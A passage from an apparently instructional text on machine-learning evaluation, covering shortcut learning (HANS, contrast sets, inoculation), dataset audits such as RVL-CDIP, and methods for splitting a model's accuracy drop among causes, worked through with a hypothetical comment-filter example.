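"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four classifiers, including BERT, on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. All four were nearly perfect on entailed pairs, where the shortcuts give the right answer, and mostly scored below 10% on the others, where they don't. This gap is better evidence of a shortcut than a low average would be, because examples that are merely hard should cause errors on both kinds of pair. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% against 92% on MNLI in an earlier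 study, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

The team then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's 392,702 training examples. Most of the retrained classifiers did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score stayed at 84%. The training data had therefore been a large part of the problem. But when the team left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT handled only some of the omitted types. It got none of the entailed passive sentences right, probably because the added pairs still included many passives that were not entailed, and BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

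### How recent models do

Small classifiers trained on MNLI still fail on HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. Automatically searching for shortcuts and then training the model to discount them raised the HANS score to 63.8% but lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested a method that edits examples to weaken one shortcut after another. The first step lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and six steps together brought it to only 62.3%. A reference method that was given the shortcut in advance reached 69.8%.

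Large language models do much better on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o without training it on either dataset, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Their BERT classifiers averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and labeled 94.7% of the HANS pairs as entailment.

A gain on HANS can be misleading. In one of their experiments, adding a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The representation exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected entailment more often. That helps on HANS, where paired sentences look alike but often differ in meaning, and hurts on ordinary pairs.

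Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for clues in a different way, by deleting all the nouns from each pair. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label. If a model's accuracy is $s_{\text{clean}}$ on intact pairs and $s_{\text{pert}}$ on damaged ones, and guessing scores $c$, the share of its above-chance performance that survives is

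$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}.$$

RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, has an $s_{\text{clean}}$ of 87.8% and an $R$ of 72 when trained on MNLI, so it still labels about 72.5% of the pairs correctly without any nouns. For seven language models that answer without reasoning first, $R$ was between 36 and 70 on MNLI but only 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

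Language models might do this because they remember MNLI from their training data, so the researchers created new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. They had 168 in the style of MNLI and another 148 written without its best-known clues, and tested eight models on both. The results suggest that the clues matter, but not much on intact sentences:

| Condition | MNLI style | Without clues |
|---|---|---|
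| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| $R$ with nouns removed | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| $R$ with only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of MNLI's clues, and the models then score lower on the MNLI-style pairs than on the clue-free ones. The models can evidently use the clues. But a model has little else to go on once the nouns are removed, so this is weak evidence that it relies on the clues when it sees the whole sentence. On intact pairs, each model scored only 1 to 5 points lower without the clues, and some of that gap may have other causes, since the clue-free hypotheses were longer. Most pairs also had only one human annotator.

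### Making a contrast set

HANS tests for a shortcut that somebody has already guessed. A contrast set needs a less specific guess, because it starts from ordinary test examples and checks whether the classifier notices small changes that matter. Gardner and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. The people who made the dataset list the abilities it is meant to test. They know its purpose better than crowd workers do.
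2. They draw examples at random from the standard test set.
3. They edit each one slightly, usually so that the right label changes. The edit should keep everything else, including any clues left by the original annotators.
4. They do not look at a classifier's answers while editing, since this would tilt the set toward one classifier's mistakes.
5. Somebody other than the editor answers the edited examples, to check that the new labels are right and the examples are no harder than the originals.

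Editing took one to three minutes per example for most of their ten datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked their new pairs with a stricter version of the last step. Volunteers labelled each pair without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept the pair only if every label matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem.

The usual score for a contrast set is consistency. Group each original example with its edits, and call the $i$-th of $M$ groups $C_i$. A group counts only if the classifier $f$ is right on every example in it:

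$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\prod_{(x,y)\in C_i} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

Suppose the company takes five comments from its standard test set and writes two edits of each.

| Comment | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Whole group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | yes |
| B | right | right | wrong | no |
| C | right | wrong | right | no |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | no |
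| E | wrong | right | right | no |

The filter's accuracy is 80% on the originals and 60% on the edits, but its consistency is 20%. Consistency also depends on the size of the groups. A filter that was right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would have a consistency of 51% on groups of three and 33% on groups of five. Consistency scores are therefore not comparable between contrast sets with different numbers of edits.

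### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues tested one strong system of the time on each dataset. All scores in a row except consistency use the same measure, which is accuracy, F1 or exact match depending on the row.

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Drop | Consistency | Edits per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
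| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| UD English | Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence fits two pictures | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 | 2.1 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Quoref | Whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
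| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 | 1.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 | 1.0 |

In the UD English row, consistency points to a possible shortcut that the parser's 64.7% accuracy on the original sentences would not have revealed. In "She ate the cake with a fork", the last phrase belongs to "ate", and in "She ate the cake with icing", it belongs to "cake". The parser got 97 of 150 original sentences right and 69 of the edited ones, but it got both versions right in only 26 pairs. It therefore got exactly one version right in 114 pairs, as would happen if a parser ignored the phrase's content and always attached it to the same word.

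The drops could also mean that the edited examples were harder or badly labelled. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering at least 100 pairs of examples themselves, with different people editing and answering. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The examples themselves may therefore explain part of the system's 15.1-point drop on Quoref, although a sample of about 100 leaves this uncertain. The researchers did not run this check on the other six datasets, including DROP, which has the largest drop.

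Other researchers have found large drops with the same method, but the size of the drop can depend heavily on the source texts. Chen and Palmer (2022), in *Contrast Sets for Stativity of English Verbs in Context*, edited nearly 300 clauses so that a verb describing a state came to describe a change, or the reverse. A BERT-based classifier scored 79.5% on the originals and 52.7% on the edits. Its score fell from 89.4% to 34.0% on the 47 clauses from a news article, but did not fall on the 19 from a journal article.

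### Leaving out one dataset at a time

If the training data combines several datasets, a team can look for shortcuts without writing new examples by leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing the classifier on it. A clue that works only within one dataset cannot help on a dataset the classifier has never seen.

Max Fomin of the security company Zenity used this method on detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin trained linear classifiers on activations, the internal numbers that a language model computes while reading a prompt, from about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out examples and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The accuracy gaps on individual datasets were 1 to 25 points. Across four language models, the AUC gap between cross-validation and unseen datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

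Six of the collection's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector can label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising their source. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time using one representation of the prompts and 89.1% using the raw activations.

That doesn't prove that the detector uses this information. To test it, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full detector with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ in a detector trained without dataset $i$:

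$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a value below 0.5, so their importance depended on a particular dataset. Yet removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Leaving out a dataset may remove the only examples of some kind of prompt, and a detector can miss an unfamiliar kind without relying on shortcuts. The datasets may also differ in what they count as malicious.

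Removing the source information does not fix the problem either. When Fomin removed the part of the activations that best identified the source, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference. Information about source and information about malice evidently overlap. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

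### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on a diagnostic set can mean that the training data lacked a certain kind of example, or that the classifier cannot learn to handle it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They continue training the classifier on a small number of examples from the diagnostic set, then test it again on the rest of that set and on the standard test set. There are three clear outcomes:

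- The diagnostic score rises close to the standard score, which stays high. The training data probably lacked such examples.
- Neither score changes. The classifier probably has a weakness that a few examples cannot repair.
- The standard score falls. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because one of them has clues that the other lacks.

The team fine-tuned classifiers on small numbers of examples from five diagnostic sets for sentence-pair inference. One set adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, to test whether a negation alone makes a classifier predict contradiction. After training on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the number in MNLI, a network called ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on this set and kept its standard score. Training on examples with misspelled words did little to improve ESIM's score on that set. A version of ESIM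 that reads individual letters did no better, so the weakness did not come only from how the network represented words.

A numerical reasoning set gave the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its standard score fell substantially. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. The set had shortcuts of its own. For example, 95% of hypotheses containing "more than" or "less than" were neutral, and three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the set.

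An inoculated classifier can do well on the negation set by learning to ignore one added phrase, without getting any better at handling negation elsewhere. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the risk that fine-tuned systems overfit to clues in the diagnostic set. It would be safer to test the inoculated classifier on a second diagnostic set that somebody else made. The added examples also need a reasonable balance of labels. If nearly all of them have the same label, the classifier may simply learn to give that answer.

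The third outcome is common enough to need checking for. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes using 100 to 300 edited examples to inoculate a system that judges statements about tables. The system's score rose on the edited examples but fell on the original test sets.

### Whether such test sets are fair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue against a change that many researchers have proposed because of results like these: replacing standard test sets with adversarial ones, which contain only examples that current models get wrong. If the examples are one model's failures, a new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes instead of fewer, because the test set has no examples that would expose the new ones. The filter also removes examples the old model handled well, even if they test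 skills essential to the task. Anyone could build a test set on which a given model scores zero by collecting its errors.

Bowman and Dahl object to test sets written by experts because experts tend to write examples of problems they already study, so the sets reflect their interests rather than the range of language people use. They would rather have better standard test sets, with more careful collection, more reliable labels and more examples.

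Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that a hypothesis-only classifier scores 54.3% on MNLI and 42.0 to 43.1% on ANLI, so adversarial collection weakened the clues in the hypothesis. But the eight language models they tested scored only 51 to 78% on intact ANLI pairs, compared with at least 93% on the new pairs without clues. ANLI is therefore difficult for reasons other than the lack of shortcuts, and a low score on it is poor evidence that a model used shortcuts elsewhere.

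The objection is weaker against contrast sets, because one model's failures do not determine what goes in them. Their editors start from a random sample of ordinary test examples and work without seeing a model's answers. Bowman and Dahl themselves list contrast sets among the promising ways to improve a benchmark, and accept that expert-written sets are useful for diagnosing particular failures. Gardner and colleagues say that a low score on their contrast sets shows that a classifier has missed something, but a high score doesn't show that it has learned the task, because no set of edits covers every relevant change.

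Bowman and Dahl are right, though, that a score on a set like HANS does not predict accuracy in use. Half the pairs in HANS break the word-overlap rules, while few pairs in MNLI do. BERT's 52% on HANS shows that it relies on the shortcut, but how much accuracy it loses in use depends on how often real inputs break the rules. Measuring that loss requires a representative sample of real inputs.

### A shortcut in the comment filter

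The company ranks words by how well they predict abuse in its training comments and finds the names of social groups near the top. Suppose 30% of all training comments are abusive, but 90% of comments that name a group are, because users often attacked one another by nationality or religion. Flagging every comment that names a group would then be correct for 90% of those comments in the standard test set, where the same pattern holds. The filter scores 91.5% on that set both for comments that name a group and for those that don't, so these results don't reveal a problem.

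On the new comments, it does. A quarter of them name a social group, and the filter scores 71.5% on those and 91.5% on the rest:

$$0.25 \times 71.5 + 0.75 \times 91.5 = 86.5.$$

If the classifier did as well on the comments that name a group as on the others, it would score 91.5% overall, the same as on the standard test set. The weakness therefore accounts for $0.25 \times 20 = 5.0$ points, the whole remaining gap. This estimate has a margin of error of at least 1.5 points either way, because only about 250 of the new comments name a group.

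The filter may score low because it relies on group names, or because those comments are difficult for some other reason. The company can test this by editing the comments. Suppose 60 of the filter's mistakes are harmless comments that it flagged, such as "My mosque is collecting coats for the shelter". The editors replace the group word with a neutral one ("My school is collecting coats for the shelter"), which leaves the label unchanged. If the filter now lets 48 of the 60 through, but only 5 when the editors instead replace a different noun in each comment, the group word was probably responsible for most of these mistakes. Without the second edit as a control, the company could not rule out that any small edit would have changed the filter's answer.

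To find out whether the training data is the problem, the company trains the filter further on 100 of the comments that name a group and tests it on the other 150. If the score on those 150 rises from about 71% to 88% and the standard score stays at 91.5%, the filter was able to learn the difference between harmful and harmless comments but had seen too few harmless ones about social groups. The company should then collect more of these from other sources and test the retrained filter on group names that did not appear in the added comments.

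## Dividing the drop among its causes

The company corrected the comment filter's scores for one cause at a time and counted the change in the gap at each step as that cause's part of the drop. The parts would add up to the full 18.0 points in any order, but the size of each part can depend on the order if two causes affect the same comments.

### Why the order matters

Suppose misspellings alone would lower a filter's accuracy by 6 points and slang alone would lower it by 5. Together they lower it by only 8, because on 3 comments in every 100 either one would be enough to make the filter fail. If a team corrects the misspellings first, the drop falls from 8 points to 5, so misspellings account for 3 points and slang for 5. If it corrects the slang first, the drop falls from 8 to 6, so slang accounts for 2 points and misspellings for 6.

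Neither order is more correct than the other. The usual compromise is to average over the orders, which gives misspellings 4.5 points and slang 3.5. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its players. If $v(C)$ is the drop when only the causes in $C$ are present, the share of cause $A$ when there is one other cause $B$ is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,v(A) + \tfrac12\,\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big] = \tfrac12\times 6 + \tfrac12\times(8-5) = 4.5.$$

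Analysts who compare two runs of a bank's forecasting model also have to divide a difference among its causes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that replacing the inputs one at a time accounts for the whole difference, whatever the order, but that the order can materially change the share attributed to each input.

The average does not measure how many points a repair would recover. Correcting only the misspellings would recover 3 points, although their average is 4.5. Calculating the average also takes a lot of data, because five causes have 32 combinations and the formula requires a score for each one.

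### The defects of RVL-CDIP

In an October 2026 audit, Larson and Leach measured the defects of the RVL-CDIP benchmark both separately and together. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned tobacco-industry pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own.

Seven undergraduates then spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. They found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fit none of the categories, 3.8% belong in a different one and 1.5% fit several. The error rate was 31% for letters and 1.5% for resumes. Most of the relabeled letters became memos, so the total depends heavily on how the auditors distinguished letters from memos.

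To find near copies, a program listed the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the images and the recognised text in detail. The auditors also counted copies of the same form with different entries as near copies, since a page's layout largely determines its category. The method misses about one matching pair in six. It found that 35.2% of the test pages have a near copy in the training set, with a share of 82% for specifications and 2% for file folders. The overall share is almost the same in the validation set, so splitting the collection again at random would not reduce the overlap.

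The shortcut in RVL-CDIP is a code that the litigants stamped on about 92% of the pages for indexing. A classifier given only the position, format and digits of these codes labeled 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with 6% for guessing. Nearly all codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

To test whether other classifiers use the codes, the auditors erased them from the test pages. Donut, a published image model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, and the seven image classifiers the auditors had trained lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Five models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP scored 0.3 to 1.8 points higher on the erased pages, so erasing the codes had not made the pages harder to classify. A sixth lost 0.6 points, all on folder covers that looked almost blank without their codes. When the auditors also erased the codes from the training pages, the loss for image classifiers shrank to between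 0.5 and 1.0 points.

Text recognition problems come from how people use the benchmark. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone who tests a text classifier on it has to extract the text first. The auditors trained four classifiers on text from Amazon's Textract and again on text from Tesseract, a free program. Accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract. That gap is larger than the 0.2 to 0.8 points between published results for successive versions of LayoutLM, a well-known document model. None of the 23 papers that used such software measured the quality of its output on RVL-CDIP.

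RVL-CDIP-N tests classifiers on 1,002 pages from other sources, mostly created after 2006 and covering 12 of the categories. The seven image classifiers lost 21.6 to 27.9 points on it, and two published image models lost 19.1 and 16.3. The text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa lost 5.7 and 3.7 points, a little more than the 3 to 4 points in the audit's summary. Four models that match images with captions, and had never trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 36 to 41 points higher on the new pages than on the old test set. So the new pages are not harder in general, and the other classifiers lost points because of what they learned in training.

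The second new set, RVL-CDIP-O, has 2,915 pages that fit none of the categories, such as court filings and sheet music. A classifier should be less confident about these, so that a person can set them aside. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the RVL-CDIP-N pages, the best of 13 trained classifiers also accepted 59.5% of the RVL-CDIP-O pages.

### Repairing the defects together

Larson and Leach then retrained 13 classifiers with corrected labels and no codes, and tested them only on pages without a detected copy in the training set. Those that needed text all used Textract. The 13 classifiers scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark, because the wrong labels had lowered the original scores by more than the copies and codes had raised them.

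The table shows the change in accuracy from each repair alone, the sum of these changes, and the change from making all three repairs at once.

| Classifier | Labels | Codes | Copies | Sum | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | +3.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| BERT (text) | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| LayoutLMv3 (both) | +2.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 | +1.7 |

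For AlexNet and BERT, the separate effects add up to a loss in accuracy, but accuracy rose. Across all 13 classifiers, the combined result was 1.2 to 1.8 points better than the sum of the separate effects.

Most of the difference arises because wrong labels are more common on pages without a copy in the training set (13.1%) than on pages with one (9.4%). Removing the copied pages therefore raises the share of wrong labels in the test set, and part of the drop attributed to copies comes from those labels. The effects of codes and wrong labels also overlap, because classifiers use the codes mostly on pages whose content doesn't support the recorded label. The codes therefore matter less once the labels are corrected.

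The order of the repairs changes their shares considerably. BERT scored 92.3% on the original test set, 95.7% with corrected labels, 89.4% without the copied pages and 93.8% with both repairs:

| Order | Labels | Copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels first | +3.4 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| Copies first | +4.4 | −2.9 | +1.5 |
| Average | +3.9 | −2.4 | +1.5 |

The auditors first compared the two defects by category and found almost no correlation between the rates of wrong labels and copies ($r = -0.03$). The overlap appeared only when they compared individual pages, so a team should record both defects for each example. Some pairs of causes are nearly independent. For example, Textract's advantage for BERT was 5.88 points with the original labels and 5.75 with the corrected ones.

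Part of the gain from the label repair comes from making the test easier. The auditors relabeled 1,166 of the 4,719 test pages with a wrong or doubtful label and removed the other 3,553. Many of the removed pages were ambiguous or fit no category, so removing them makes the test easier for any classifier. The repair also doesn't address overlap with pretraining data. Several models, including LayoutLMv3, were pretrained on the archive RVL-CDIP came from, and that data included the test pages with their codes.

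### Separating changed inputs from changed labels

Statistical methods can split a drop without relabelling or repairing anything, but they split it into fewer parts. DISDE, the method Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) present in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimates how much of a drop comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in how labels depend on them.

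Let $P$ be the old population and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the classifier's error rates on input $x$ in each. We can compare these two rates only for inputs that occur in both populations. DISDE therefore defines a shared population $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both, and splits the rise in the error rate into three terms:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

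Nobody can draw examples from $S$ directly, so the method reweights the old and new examples. It trains a second classifier to predict whether an example is old or new, then weights each old example by the estimated probability that it is new and each new example by the estimated probability that it is old. This requires labelled examples from both populations, but far fewer new ones than training a new classifier would.

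The team tested DISDE on US census data, with a classifier that predicts whether a person has a job. They knew what they had changed. The table gives each term in points.

| Change | Familiar but harder | Changed labels | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia, tested in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained with too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

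The standard errors are at most about 1.3 points, and the largest term identifies the correct cause each time. Dividing the drop also helps in choosing a remedy. In the third case, the training data included older people, so giving them more weight raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In the second case, the training data included no older people, so the team had to add data from all ages.

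The label term can be nonzero even if nobody labelled anything differently. In the Maryland example, the researchers had left education out of the data. People in Maryland have more education on average, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the comment filter, the label term would combine the effects of wrong labels, changed rules and any missing information.

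The split also depends on how the company describes the inputs. If it describes each comment only by whether it names a social group, DISDE would count the errors from the filter's shortcut as a change in the labels, because the filter's error rate on comments that name a group rises from 8.5% in the standard test set to 28.5% in the new one. If the company uses the full text, harmless comments about a mosque are a kind of input that was rare in the standard test set, and the same errors count as a change in the inputs.

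If the second classifier uses the full text, it may nearly always tell old comments from new ones, in which case the two populations hardly overlap and the estimates rest on a few comments. Cai and colleagues say the decomposition is invalid when there is no overlap at all. The decomposition also compares only two populations at a time, and it does not work for F1, which is not an average over examples. It is still in use. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies it through the open-source package WhyShift.

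Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address the lack of overlap between old and new inputs. If the old collection has no comments in Welsh, we cannot know from the data how the old annotators would have labelled them, so the change in labels can take any value under older definitions. Chen and Xia instead match old and new inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport, and compare the labels of matched inputs. This always gives a definite value, which a team can estimate from samples. However, the value depends on how the team measures distance between inputs, and the paper uses it to set an upper limit on the new error rate, not to divide an observed drop.

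### Averaging over every order

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value to divide a drop. The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The graph breaks the data into mechanisms, such as the distribution of patients' ages and the distribution of their blood pressure given their age. The method reweights old examples to estimate the classifier's performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms. It then averages the effect of switching each mechanism from old to new over all the orders in which the mechanisms could be switched.

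A small example from the paper shows why the order matters even with two mechanisms. Inputs have mean $\mu_1$ in the old data and $\mu_2$ in the new. The true slope relating labels to inputs changes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, and the model uses a fixed slope $\phi$. If the inputs change first, they raise the squared error by $(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)(\theta_1-\phi)^2$. If the slope changes first, the inputs then add $(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)(\theta_2-\phi)^2$. For a model that had learned the old slope exactly, the change in inputs adds no error if it comes first but may add a lot if it comes second. The Shapley value for the inputs is the average of these two amounts.

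The team also trained a model on data from Midwestern hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested it on data from Southern ones. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that the age distribution differed. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age. Retraining with added data on older patients reduced the drop by 36.6%. In another test, on tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the drops to differences in the images and little to differences in the labels.

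These results depend on the strong assumptions that the causal graph is known, that every variable in it is observed, and that the old data include every kind of example that occurs in the new data. The right attribution depends on the graph. Zhang and colleagues construct two cases with the same loss in performance but different correct attributions, because the inputs cause the labels in one and the labels cause the inputs in the other. The weights are also noisy. For the comment filter, the inputs are whole comments, so the graph would have little more than two mechanisms.

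### Methods since 2024

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine reweighting with regression so that the estimates remain valid if some of the fitted models are wrong, but their method still requires a causal model. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, divide each part of the drop among individual variables without a causal model.

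An average drop can also hide a large one in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether any subgroup above a chosen size loses more than a chosen amount, and whether a change in inputs or in labels is responsible. They then look for variables that could explain the loss and keep each one unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset can leave many possible explanations.

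In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider faults in how software records the inputs, a cause that other methods ignore. Their example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, or because a database error replaces their activity with zeros. The team simulated both cases and tried to estimate the new F1 score without new labels. Reweighting old users to match the new data assumes the population changed. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes only the recording changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

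| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true. When both changes happen, each gives worse results than assuming that nothing has changed. A team should therefore check for recording faults before using any of them, for example by confirming that the new comments went through the same text-cleaning software as the old ones.

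### The comment filter's 18 points

The table shows the company's corrections in the order in which it made them.

| Correction | Points | Standard test set | New comments | Remaining gap | Margin as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0 | 76.0 | 18.0 ± 2.7 | 15% |
| Label errors | 5.0 | 93.0 | 80.0 | 13.0 ± 2.8 | 22% |
| Labelling rules | 4.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 9.0 ± 2.6 | 29% |
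| Harder examples | 2.5 | 93.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 ± 2.4 | 37% |
| Leakage | 1.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 ± 2.5 | 50% |
| Shortcut | 5.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 0.0 ± 2.4 | – |

Half of the drop comes from the labels in the test sets, through label errors and labelling rules. Leakage inflated the filter's score on the standard test set. Another part of the drop arises because the new comments include harder examples, although the filter does get many of them wrong. Only the last 5.0 points indicate a defect that the company could remove by training the filter on better data.

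Even the parts of the drop that come from the test sets would differ in size for another classifier. On RVL-CDIP, correcting the labels and retraining raised LayoutLMv3's score by 2.7 points and a simple word-counting classifier's by 4.5.

The margin of error stays at about 2.5 points while the gap shrinks, so each remaining part is less certain than the one before. The margins also account only for random variation in which comments the company sampled, not for its choices, such as counting a comment as easy if nine of ten annotators agree on it. If the company had measured leakage by retraining the filter and found half a point instead of 1.5, a full point of the drop would be unexplained.

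A remaining gap of zero does not prove that the list of causes is complete, since another cause worth two points could fall within the margin of error. Naming the last cause by elimination would be worse. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which diagnoses credit-scoring models, tests for changes in the mix of borrowers and then attributes the rest of the decline to the model itself, including any part due to untested causes. The company has better evidence for the shortcut, because it compared comments with and without group names and edited the names out.

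The order matters here as well, because the new labelling rules and the shortcut affect some of the same comments. Changing from the new rules to the old ones turned 60 of the filter's mistakes into correct answers and 20 correct answers into mistakes. Suppose the 20 are attacks on nationalities or religions, which the filter flagged because they name a group. The new rules count such attacks as abusive, so the shortcut gave the right answer there. Suppose the 60 are attacks on groups that the filter had not learned to flag, such as cyclists. With the other three corrections in place, the scores on the new comments would be:

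| | Filter as it is | Filter without the weakness on group names |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Old rules | 86.5 | 91.5 |

Starting from 82.5%, changing the rules first attributes 4.0 points of the drop to the rules and 5.0 to the shortcut, as in the company's calculation. Repairing the shortcut first attributes only 1.0 point to the shortcut and 8.0 to the rules. Averaging the two orders gives 6.0 points for the rules and 3.0 for the shortcut. If the company intends to enforce the new definition of abuse, repairing the shortcut alone would raise the filter's score by about one point. Most of the remaining loss would come from attacks on groups that the filter learned to ignore from the old training labels.

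## What a leaderboard score is still worth

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one standard test set. Readers may take it as evidence that a model will be about as accurate in use as it was on the test, that a model near the top is better than one further down, and that the models have the ability the benchmark is named after. A score drop is direct evidence only about the first of these claims. Every model can lose 15 points without the order changing, and a test can give stable scores and a stable order without measuring the ability it is named after.

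Suppose another firm's filter scored 92.0% on the 5,000 standard comments, two percentage points below the company's own. The company wants to know whether the rival filter is really worse.

### The score as a forecast

A score on a standard test set predicts accuracy on new examples from the same source, labelled in the same way. Even a careful replication can fail to meet those conditions. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested, from 2018, fell to 90% top-5 accuracy on their new images. ImageNet competition winners had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop was about as large as the gain from five years of research.

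A team that has run several models on both test sets can correct the forecast. The straight lines that Recht and colleagues fitted to their scores are, in percent,

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \;\;\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2 \;\;\text{(ImageNet)}.$$

A network that scores 80% on ImageNet should therefore score about 68.6% on the replication. Each fitted line applies only to its own pair of test sets, and only to accuracies like those used to fit it. The CIFAR-10 line, for example, gives negative accuracies for any model below 43%. Without a second test set, no line can be fitted, and the published score is a poor guide to accuracy on other data.

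### When the order of the models carries over

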